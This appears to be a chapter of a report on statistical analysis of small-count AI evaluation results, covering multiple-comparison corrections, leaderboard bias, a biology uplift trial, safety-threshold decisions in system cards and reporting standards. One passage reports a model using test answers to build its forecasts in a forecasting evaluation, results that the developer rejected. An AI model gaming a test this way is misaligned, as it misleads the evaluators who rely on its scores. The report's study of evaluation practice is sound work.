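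The table applies the three corrections to eight hypothetical categories. The four p-values not shown are all above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |

Without a correction, all four differences are significant. Only the first remains significant with Bonferroni, the first two with Holm, and all four with Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm suits a published claim that a model is better in a particular category, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for categories that deserve more testing, where a false alarm only leads to some extra runs.

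Correcting for multiple comparisons matters even on very large tests. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction but would have been without it. Chandrahas had only total scores, so the tests were unpaired, and a paired analysis might have found some of these gaps significant.

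Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences in small categories much harder to detect. In the example with 20 items and a true difference of 10 points, a Bonferroni correction for eight categories raises the smallest significant difference from 31 points to 43 and reduces the power from 10% to about 2%. Arawjo also warns that common corrections such as Bonferroni can be too strict for AI evaluations, where comparisons often share the same items and are therefore strongly dependent. An evaluator can avoid much of the loss of power by naming the few categories of interest before seeing the results and correcting only for those.

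### Regression to the mean

When an evaluator picks out an extreme score and repeats the test with new items, the second score is usually closer to the average. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because the first score was extreme partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the new items. The formula that estimates a true subscore from an observed one also predicts the average retest score. With a reliability of 0.5, a model that scored 20 points above the average will typically score 10 points above it on the retest. Many of the teaching candidates with low science scores likewise did much better on a second short test.

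Regression to the mean can make useless training look effective. Suppose a developer gives a model extra training in the worst of the eight equal categories, where it scored 34%, and then tests it on new items. The score will rise to 50% on average even if the training did nothing. Retesting on the same items reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because luck in the choice of items stays the same while luck in the runs changes. A better check is to test both the original and the trained model on the new items and compare their scores.

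Leaderboards have the same problem, because the top model's score probably benefited from luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this by randomly splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half. They picked the top model on one half and scored it again on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points.

Xu and colleagues reduced this error to 0.73 points with a special bootstrap:

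1. Draw a random sample of tasks that is smaller than the full set, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the models on the sample, and note how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
4. Scale the average down to the size of the full set and subtract it from the leader's score.

The sample has to be smaller than the full set because the ordinary bootstrap can fail when several models are almost tied, which is when luck matters most.

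On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, the method lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. An increase that small is weak evidence of a better model, though those seven weren't necessarily due to luck.

The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. If the same models stayed in contention, a correction of 0.9 points on 500 tasks would become 4.5 points on a category of 20. The method assumes that tasks are independent and that the set of models is fixed, so it doesn't cover variants that a developer tested but never published.

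### Which effect sizes mislead at small counts?

A difference in percentage points is right on average if nobody selects it for being large. Two other common effect sizes are harder to interpret when counts are small.

**Ratios** are unstable when the baseline is close to zero. Suppose one model fails in 1 of 1,000 runs and another in 3 of 1,000. The second looks three times as dangerous, but two more failures by the first model would make them equal. The standard error of the natural logarithm of a ratio of two rates is approximately

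√( 1/*x* + 1/*y* )

where *x* and *y* are the two counts of events. With counts of 1 and 3 it is 1.15, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio from about 0.3 to 29. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a rough interval from −0.2 to 0.6. The data therefore rule out a large absolute difference but hardly limit the ratio at all.

If the baseline count is zero, the ratio is undefined. Some analysts add a small number to both counts, but the ratio then depends on which number they choose. For 0 and 3 failures in equal numbers of runs, adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 7, and adding 1 gives a ratio of 4.

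Odds ratios can also confuse readers by making a result sound larger than the ratio of success rates does. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so success rates of 60% and 50% have a ratio of 1.2 but an odds ratio of 1.5. For rare events, the two ratios are almost equal. Bowyer and colleagues find that the standard interval for an odds ratio, based on Fisher's exact test, is too wide when there are few items, while a Bayesian interval has close to its stated coverage.

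**Standardized differences** divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the scores. They allow comparisons between tests with different scales, but noise makes the standard deviation too large and the effect too small:

observed standardized difference = true standardized difference × √reliability

Suppose open-weight and closed models differ by one standard deviation of true ability in both mathematics and engineering. If the subscores have the reliabilities estimated for Humanity's Last Exam, 0.81 in mathematics and 0.50 in engineering, the observed differences would be about 0.90 and 0.71 standard deviations. A reader might conclude that the groups differ less in engineering, although the engineering subscore is only noisier. Dividing each observed difference by the square root of the subscore's reliability corrects this on average, but with a few dozen models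 the reliability estimate is very uncertain.

### A randomized trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial whose main result depends on a very small count. Researchers tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience carry out the steps for producing a virus. They randomly assigned 153 participants to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

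Only nine people completed all three, 4 of the 77 with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the language-model group would have raised it to 0.99, and two more to 1.18.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given them about 90% power, but the tasks were much harder than that. At the observed baseline, they calculated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. With five successes in the internet group, the other group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times as many, for a significant result on the trial's one-sided test. If the true effect was a doubling, any significant result would therefore have exaggerated it.

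The researchers also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The interval's upper limit matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence.

This estimate depends heavily on sharing information between tasks. For the core sequence, the raw ratio is 0.79, but the statistical model estimates 1.32. That shift is reasonable if language models help about equally with every task, which seems doubtful from the participants' chat logs. The language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people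 had succeeded.

The cell-growing task had far more successes. The success rate was 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without, with a p-value of 5.9%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 2.5%. The second result is significant by itself, but the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks among the secondary outcomes would require a p-value of 1.25% or less. The group with language models also finished this task about six days earlier (p-value 2%), so a real benefit seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

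The trial makes a large effect unlikely for these novices, these tasks and mid-2025 models, because both intervals exclude an increase of more than about 2.6 times. The results are consistent with a doubling, no effect, or a modest reduction in success. They don't rule out a larger effect for newer models, more skilled users, or people with specialised biology software.

The ratio also means something different for each task. In the internet group, 55.3% succeeded at growing cells, so help could raise that rate by a factor of at most 1.8. For the core sequence, a factor of 2.6 would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

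The researchers had more data on partial progress than on the nine completions. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is much weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons, because the same people appear in every step and anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that treated each participant's furthest step as one result estimated the probability of a benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

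## When can a safety claim rest on a small count?

Safety decisions often depend on whether one model meets a fixed standard. A developer may need to know whether the model can carry out a dangerous task at all, or whether it succeeds often enough to need stronger safeguards. Three successes in ten attempts can be plenty of evidence that the model can do the task, but almost no evidence that it succeeds often enough to need those safeguards.

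### Can, cannot, and below the threshold

One verified success is enough to show that a model can do a task, even if the evaluation included only ten attempts.

The success does have to be real. Anthropic gives an example in its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a report on how it tested the model. In the hard version of a forecasting task, the model seemed to beat a human expert's result in two trials. The transcripts showed that both times it had used the test answers to build or choose its forecasts. Anthropic rejected both results, leaving no successes.

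One success also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Cybench is a public set of cybersecurity challenges. On the part that Anthropic used, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 90% of attempts on average and solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. But a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would still have a 96% chance of solving a given challenge at least once in 30 attempts. The difference matters much more to an attacker who gets a single chance than to one who can keep trying.

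The claim that a model cannot do a task is much harder to support. Failures only put an upper limit on the success rate, as the rule of three does for clean runs, and ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. An evaluator can therefore only claim the model succeeds less often than some stated rate.

The claim that the model is below the threshold requires the upper bound, not just the score, to be below the threshold.

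### Getting the model's best performance

The claims "cannot" and "below the threshold" also need adequate elicitation, which means a serious effort to get the model's best performance. Evaluators try better prompts, more tools and better scaffolds, and they test versions without safety training so that refusals don't hide an ability. A confidence interval applies only to the set-up the evaluator used. A poor set-up lowers the score in every run, so more runs narrow the interval without correcting the error.

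Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the scaffold can affect a result. In one task, the model had to make code run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. An evaluator who used only the standard scaffold would have concluded that the model couldn't match 40 hours of expert work on this task.

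Poor elicitation can make newer models look weaker than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports their scores on an internal suite of AI research tasks, where a score below 0.6 counted as evidence that a model could not replace a junior researcher. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440. Anthropic was still looking for the cause, but noted that it had tuned the prompts and configuration mainly for Sonnet 3.7. All three scores were far below 0.6, so the conclusion probably still holds, but the size of the margin is doubtful.

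Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and uses the highest score any of them reached. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates ability. This is a flaw on a leaderboard, but it lowers the risk of wrongly concluding that a model is below a threshold.

### A threshold of 50% on 40 items

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of some class of problems, and the evaluator has 40 independent problems from that class. A rule that clears any model solving 19 or fewer will sometimes clear one that is well above the threshold, because a model with a true success rate of 60% will score that low about 7% of the time.

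A stricter rule clears the model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its solve rate is below 50%. A model with a true solve rate of 50% solves 14 or fewer of the 40 problems 4.0% of the time and 15 or fewer 7.7% of the time, so the bound is below 50% only at 14 correct (35%) or fewer. At 19 correct, the upper bound is about 61.5%.

The table shows how often each rule clears a model.

| True success rate | Cleared at 19 or fewer | Cleared at 14 or fewer |
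|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 81% |
| 40% | 87% | 32% |
| 50% | 44% | 4% |
| 60% | 7% | 0.1% |

The stricter rule almost never clears a model with a true rate of 60%, but it also fails to clear about two-thirds of models with a true rate of 40%, even though they are below the threshold. With 40 problems, no cut-off avoids both errors. An evaluator would need about 150 problems to clear a model with a true rate of 40% in 80% of tests while clearing one with a true rate of 50% in no more than 5%.

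### How the costs of mistakes set the rule

The choice between 19 and 14 depends on what each mistake costs. A false alarm means adding safeguards that the model didn't need, with extra expense and perhaps a delayed release. A miss means leaving out safeguards that it did need. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* is the cost of a miss, and *P* is the probability that the model is above the threshold given its score, then adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

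*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the evaluator should add safeguards when *P* is above 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, *P* only has to exceed 5%. The next table gives the corresponding cut-offs for the 40-problem test, using a flat prior.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Add safeguards if *P* exceeds | Highest score that clears the model |
|---|---|---|
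| Equal | 50% | 19 of 40 |
| 4 times | 20% | 17 of 40 |
| 19 times | 5% | 14 of 40 |
| 99 times | 1% | 12 of 40 |

Comparing the score directly with the threshold in effect treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The usual 95% standard is a convention that in effect treats a miss as about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The right ratio might be much higher for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, or lower if the developer can easily add the safeguards later.

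The cut-off also depends on the prior. A flat prior gives a 50% chance, before the test, that the model is above the threshold. If earlier versions came close to the threshold and the new one is probably better, that chance might be 75%, which would lower the cut-off for a ratio of 19 from 14 to 13.

An evaluator can also set two thresholds and postpone the decision when a score falls between them. For its long virology tasks, Anthropic rules out the capability of concern at scores below 50%, treats it as present above 80%, and requires further evaluation for scores in between.

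Several of Anthropic's decisions follow the same logic. It hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, but it released the model with them because it couldn't clearly rule out the need. In a test from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic would rule out the ability to do two to eight hours of software work only if the success rate was below 20%. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29.

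A model with a true rate of 20% would have only a 3% chance of scoring at least as high as Opus 4, but a 21% chance of scoring at least as high as Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's score of 8 out of 29 is therefore weak evidence that its true rate is above 20%, and no evidence that it is below 20%, which was the claim the test had to support. Anthropic stopped using the test to rule anything out, which was the right response to both results.

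### Anthropic's hard software problems

From May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic's system cards also reported a threshold on the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix a real fault in a software project and the fix has to pass a set of tests. Anthropic selected the problems that, by one estimate, would take an engineer more than an hour. There were 42 at first, and 45 from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card onwards. The threshold was an average above 50% over ten runs.

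Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 reports a score of 20.4 out of 45 for the model, against a threshold of 22.5, and also lists the score for Opus 4.1. The *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, published two months later, reports 21 out of 45.

Every model in the table scored below 50%. The last column gives an estimated one-sided 95% upper bound on each model's success rate for similar problems. Anthropic didn't publish results for each problem, so the bound depends on an assumption about how consistent the model is. The lower figure applies if 60% of the variance in single-run results comes from differences between problems, as in the earlier ten-item example. The higher figure applies if the model always gets the same result on the same problem.

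| Model | Card | Average solved | Score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 46% to 49% |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 49% to 52% |
| Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 54% to 56% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 55% to 58% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 56% to 59% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | 57% to 59% |
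| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 58% to 60% |

The bound stays below 50% under both assumptions only for Sonnet 4. For Opus 4, the result depends on the assumption, and for the other five models the test doesn't exclude a true rate above 50%. If Sonnet 4.5 had a true rate of exactly 50%, it would score 45.3% or lower about a quarter of the time. The errors in the seven scores are also linked, because all the models answered nearly the same problems.

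The threshold was supposed to measure whether a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, so the relevant claim is broader than accuracy on these 45 problems. The narrower claim is easier to support. Under the first assumption, its standard error with ten runs is about 1.5 points. Sonnet 4.5's score is about three standard errors below 50%, so the model was almost certainly below the threshold on this set. Sonnet 4.6's score is only 1.2 standard errors below, and its upper bound is 50.7%.

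Other details could move these scores by more than the remaining margin:

- **The change in the problem set.** Sonnet 4.5 seems to have improved on Opus 4.1, from 43.8% to 45.3%. But three problems were new, and Sonnet 4.5 could have solved anywhere from none to all of them. On the original 42 problems its score was therefore between 41.4% and 48.6%, so it may have been worse than Opus 4.1.
- **The prompt.** Anthropic found that a different prompt raised Opus 4.6's score on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from 80.84% to 81.4%, or by about 2.8 problems. If the whole gain had come from the 45 hard problems, the score on those would have risen from 21.24 to about 24, above the threshold. Some of the gain probably came from easier problems or from chance.
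- **Faulty tests.** If the tests for just three problems wrongly rejected correct solutions, and Sonnet 4.6 therefore never passed them, its score on the other 42 would be 51.7%.

The test's verdicts are more cautious because problems that take just over an hour are probably easier than the two-to-eight-hour tasks in the definition. A model that solves half of these problems may solve a smaller share of the longer ones.

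### How much weight the result carried

These narrow margins are less worrying because Anthropic gave the test a limited role, and important decisions did not depend on them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, set several levels of ability in AI research and development. The hard problems tested only for the lowest level, which Anthropic called a checkpoint. Reaching it would have called for the security measures in the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, among other steps.

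Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 anyway, so a few more solved problems would not have changed the level of protection. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had met all the checkpoint's requirements. Sonnet 4 is the only model of the seven in the table that Anthropic released under the weaker ASL-2 standard, and its score also gives the clearest evidence of being below the threshold.

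The more important question was whether a model had reached the next level, AI R&D-4, which means it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. For Sonnet 4.5, the answer rested on the internal research suite and a staff survey. The model scored 0.514 on the suite, below the 0.6 limit, and none of the seven researchers surveyed thought it could fully replace a junior colleague.

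These two sources soon became less clear as well. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the suite, just above the limit of 0.6. Anthropic had said that a score above the limit would call for closer scrutiny but had not said it would prove the ability. It decided that Opus 4.5 had not reached AI R&D-4, partly because none of 18 heavy users of the model thought it could fully automate the job. In the same card, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report would meet the main additional requirement of AI R&D-4 whether or not a model had reached that level, so Anthropic no longer expected the capability tests to be decisive.

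When the evidence can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is sensible for a developer to adopt the safeguards either way. A missed crossing then does much less harm, and the exact score matters less.

### Surveys are small counts too

Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 on the research suite, and most of Anthropic's other automated tests had become too easy to rule anything out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reports that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding and tools.

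At first, eleven said that this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered yes. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with a yes, and all five either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection.

The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings. But Anthropic describes following up only with people who answered yes, so any mistakes among the 11 who answered no would have remained. The two counts support very different claims. If the 16 were a random sample of staff, none out of 16 would give an upper bound of 17% on the share who hold this view, while five out of 16 would give a 95% Wilson interval of 14% to 56%. It would be fairer to question everyone again, or to ask a new group a clearer question.

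The earlier surveys were also small. For Opus 4, none of the four participants believed the model could replace a junior researcher, which gives an upper bound of 53% on the share of staff who would believe it. Anthropic's standard for ruling out AI R&D-4 was that fewer than half of the participants should believe this, so four people could meet the standard without showing that a majority of the staff disagreed. The bound is 35% for Sonnet 4.5, which had seven participants, and 15% for Opus 4.5, which had 18. The participants were not random samples, and their answers are opinions about the model's ability, which may all be wrong in the same direction.

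Anthropic called the case for Opus 4.6 more tenuous than for any earlier model. For Sonnet 4.6, it described a "gray zone" where AI R&D-4 is hard to rule out and the distance to the threshold is unclear.

In April 2026, Anthropic published its first system card under a new version of the policy, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now puts less emphasis on whether single tests rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The new threshold for AI research is whether a model can compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not, but with less confidence than for any previous model. Because the model had reached the ceiling of many objectively scored tests, Anthropic relied more on capability trends, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its own staff, which it calls subjective. Larger counts on those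 tests would not have helped, because a test that a model nearly always passes can't show that the model lacks a higher level of ability.

### Ten attempts on one network

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated computer network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. One model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the same model did so in 6 of 10.

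The three verified successes in the first result are enough to show that the model can complete this range, and the seven failures don't weaken that conclusion.

The claim that the newer checkpoint is better has much less support. The Wilson intervals for the success rate are 11% to 60% for the older checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one, and an exact test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.37. With flat priors, there is about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate. This is a good reason to expect an improvement, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, each checkpoint would need about 42 attempts for an 80% chance of a significant difference.

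The first result also could not have shown that the model was below a 50% threshold, because a model that succeeds half the time will have three or fewer successes in ten attempts 17% of the time. Anyone who had concluded from the 30% score that the model usually fails would have had to reconsider after the second test.

All 20 attempts were on one network, so the intervals describe only how often each version completes this range. Counting the completed steps would use more of the data, but the steps within an attempt are not independent, as in the biology trial.

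### METR's longest tasks

METR's time horizon is a different kind of threshold. METR measures how long skilled people take on each task in its suite, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

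METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five take 16 hours or longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Without the fitted curve, five long tasks provide very little evidence about a model's success rate. A model with a 50% chance on each would succeed on all five 3% of the time and on at least four 19% of the time. The results would therefore show whether its success rate on such long tasks is above or below 50% only if it succeeded on all five or failed all five. The fitted curve adds information from the many shorter tasks, but using it requires assuming that success keeps declining with length in the same way beyond the range where most of the data lie.

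The figure in "at least 16 hours" reflects where the suite runs out of tasks, though it is also easy to misread as a statistical lower bound. The lower limit of the interval is 8.5 hours, so the result only just supports a claim that the model's horizon is longer than an eight-hour working day. If a policy set a threshold of 40 hours, the result could not show whether the model was above or below it. Narrowing the interval would require many more long tasks, each taking a skilled person at least two working days.

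## What should a report of small-count subscores state?

A chemistry subscore of 45% could mean 9 right answers out of 20 or 450 out of 1,000. The Wilson interval is 26% to 66% for the first and 42% to 48% for the second, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which applies. Several organisations have published guidance on what evaluators should disclose, though most of it concerns whole evaluations rather than their categories.

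### What existing guidance requires

The strictest rules for subscores come from educational testing. Sinharay and colleagues cite two from the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish together. Under Standard 5.12, testers should report an individual's score only after establishing its validity, reliability and comparability. Under Standard 1.12, a test that provides several scores needs evidence that they are distinct.

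Some testers have dropped subscores for this reason. A committee of experts identified seven skill areas in iSkills, a test of information and communication technology literacy, but the results showed only one underlying factor, so the testers report only an overall score. Others are less careful. Sinharay and colleagues mention a state school test with seven subscores based on five questions each.

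*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft voluntary guidance on automated AI benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March.

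*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) builds on this draft and still cites it rather than a final version. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies. The network recommends reporting uncertainty, running each item several times, and using a power analysis where possible to choose the number of items. It also advises evaluators to measure the components of a broad ability separately, which produces more subscores, but it sets no minimum number of items for each component.

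A report should count only the items behind the final score, which can be far fewer than the category contains. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and if they use the same items for the final score, the score will be too high. The network therefore suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for these adjustments and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported result. It calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of items used for adjustments matters more. In a category of 50 items, this split leaves 10 to 15 for the final score. For a model that scores about 50%, the Wilson interval would then extend 23 to 26 points to each side instead of 13.

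The network also notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Without a subscore's item count, readers have little basis for judging the last two, because they can't tell how much the score would change with new items.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval for similar questions is 74% to 89%. The reference to similar questions makes clear that the interval is for generalized accuracy. The post doesn't name the method, but the numbers match the Wilson interval, while the usual normal approximation would give 76% to 90%.

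ISED Canada adds that scores of 83 and 87 may not show a real difference, because their intervals overlap. That is correct for 100 questions, but two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A report that compares two models should therefore give an interval for the difference between their scores.

### STREAM

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A model report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

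Several of the criteria concern counts and uncertainty. An evaluator has to state:

- how many distinct items the model answered, and, if these were a subset of a longer test, how many items the full test has and how the evaluator chose them;
- an interval or other measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level for any interval;
- how many runs the results include;
- which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator set these thresholds before the test.

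For human comparison groups, evaluators also have to state how many people took part and the uncertainty of the participants' average score.

None of the 28 criteria in *STREAM* concerns scores by category, so a report could earn full marks while publishing 20 subscores without item counts. Even one of its own exemplary answers describes an invented test in which a model's best run got seven more questions right than average, mostly in "the two most concerning subject matter categories", but doesn't give the number of questions in either category.

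The examples also don't state whether an interval is for benchmark accuracy or for accuracy on similar questions. The invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The limits are two standard errors from the average if the standard error is 8.2/√10, or 2.6 points. This calculation includes only the variation between runs on the same questions, so the interval is for benchmark accuracy. An interval for accuracy on similar questions would also have to include variation between questions.

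### Consistent and scattered failures

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should make repeated runs a basic requirement rather than an optional setting. The researchers tested 14 frontier models with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but dependability improved only slightly. The researchers call this dependability "reliability", which is different from the reliability of a score. A model that always fails the same tasks is perfectly consistent, whether or not its score can distinguish it from other models.

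Repeated runs can distinguish models that have the same score. Suppose two models each succeed in 35 of 50 runs (70%), with five runs on each of ten tasks. Model A always solves the same seven tasks and never solves the other three, while Model B has a 70% chance of success on every task. A developer can investigate the three tasks A fails, but B's failures could occur on any task.

Their scores also have different uncertainties. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is about 6.5 points for B but about 15 points for A, because a new set of tasks could contain more or fewer of the kind A can't do. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is zero for A and still about 6.5 points for B. Readers can calculate these standard errors only if the report gives the results for each task.

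The Princeton researchers also want reports to include the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count the same in an average. When there are only a few failures, an evaluator can describe each one, which is often more useful than reporting a rate, as with the three incidents Anthropic found in 141,006 runs.

### Minimum counts

Government statistical agencies often withhold figures for groups with too few respondents, partly because the figures are imprecise and partly to protect people's privacy, which isn't a concern for benchmark items. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule, but the choice of rule matters.

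Sinharay and colleagues' simulations suggest a minimum of roughly 20 items per subscore. In the Humanity's Last Exam sample, this rule would allow a chemistry score based on 22 questions and exclude an engineering score based on 18, although their estimated reliabilities are similar (0.55 and 0.50). It would also allow a category of 21 prompts made up of seven requests, each worded three ways. Any minimum should therefore count independent items and can only be a rough guide.

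Averaging over many models doesn't remove the need for a minimum number of questions. Sinharay and colleagues warn that people often expect errors to cancel out when they average short subscores over many test-takers. If 29 models answer the same 18 engineering questions, averaging their scores reduces the noise from individual models. But if those questions happen to be unusually hard, every model's score will be too low, and so will the average.

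A limit on the width of the interval can be dangerously misleading for safety results, even though width measures precision more directly than the number of items does. The table shows what would happen if an evaluator tested ten independent items per category and published only categories with a 95% Wilson interval no wider than 30 points.

| Failures in 10 items | 95% Wilson interval | Width | Published? |
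|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% | 28 points | Yes |
| 1 | 2% to 40% | 39 points | No |
| 3 | 11% to 60% | 50 points | No |
| 6 | 31% to 83% | 52 points | No |
| 10 | 72% to 100% | 28 points | Yes |

A limit on the width of the interval selects for extreme scores, because the interval is narrowest near 0% and 100%. With ten items per category, such a limit can lead an evaluator to publish every category with zero or ten failures and hide every category with one to nine. A minimum number of failures would hide the categories with no failures. A minimum number of items doesn't depend on the results, and an evaluator can apply it before running the test.

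### Suppress or publish?

The argument for leaving out weak subscores is that people act on them. Readers may choose a model because it leads in a category with 18 questions, even if the report includes an uncertainty interval, since rankings and bar charts draw attention to the scores. When the total score predicts the true value of a subscore better than the observed subscore does, leaving the subscore out can lead to better decisions.

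This argument is weaker for safety results. If a model fails 6 of 10 items in one hazard category, a 20-item minimum would remove the result from the report. Yet six failures prove that the model can fail in this way, and that many would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were 10%. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting maximum scores as well as means in most cases, because one dangerous answer can matter even when typical answers are harmless.

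Publishing every subscore with an interval avoids hiding such a signal. But a suite with 314 risk categories will produce some alarming scores by chance, and a reader who looks only at the worst ones will be misled even if the scores have intervals.

The best compromise depends on whether the subscores describe abilities or hazards. For abilities, an evaluator can merge small categories or leave them out of charts and rankings, using a rule fixed before the test. For hazards, the evaluator should always publish the number of failures and the number of items, even if both are too small to support a percentage or a ranking. In either case, the report should list the categories it leaves out and how many items each has. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a category was left out because it had too few items or because its score was embarrassing.

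### Releasing the result for each item

An evaluator can also publish the result of every run on every item. NIST suggests in the draft that evaluators consider reporting item-level results along with totals, and the Princeton researchers would also have them report how much results vary between runs on each task.

Item-level results let readers count the items that one model got right and the other got wrong, which they need to calculate the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Suppose one report gives model A's score as 10 of 20 and another gives model B's as 12 of the same 20. Without item-level results, the number of such items could be anywhere from 2 to 18, and the standard error anywhere from 6.7 to 21.1 percentage points.

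They would also have settled some of the doubts about Anthropic's tests on hard software problems. Readers could have seen how consistent each model was, calculated the upper bounds without assuming a level of consistency, and compared Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on the 42 problems that both attempted. When someone finds a faulty item, readers can remove it and rescore every model without rerunning the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent model reports with STREAM, argues more broadly that more detailed reports would help a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

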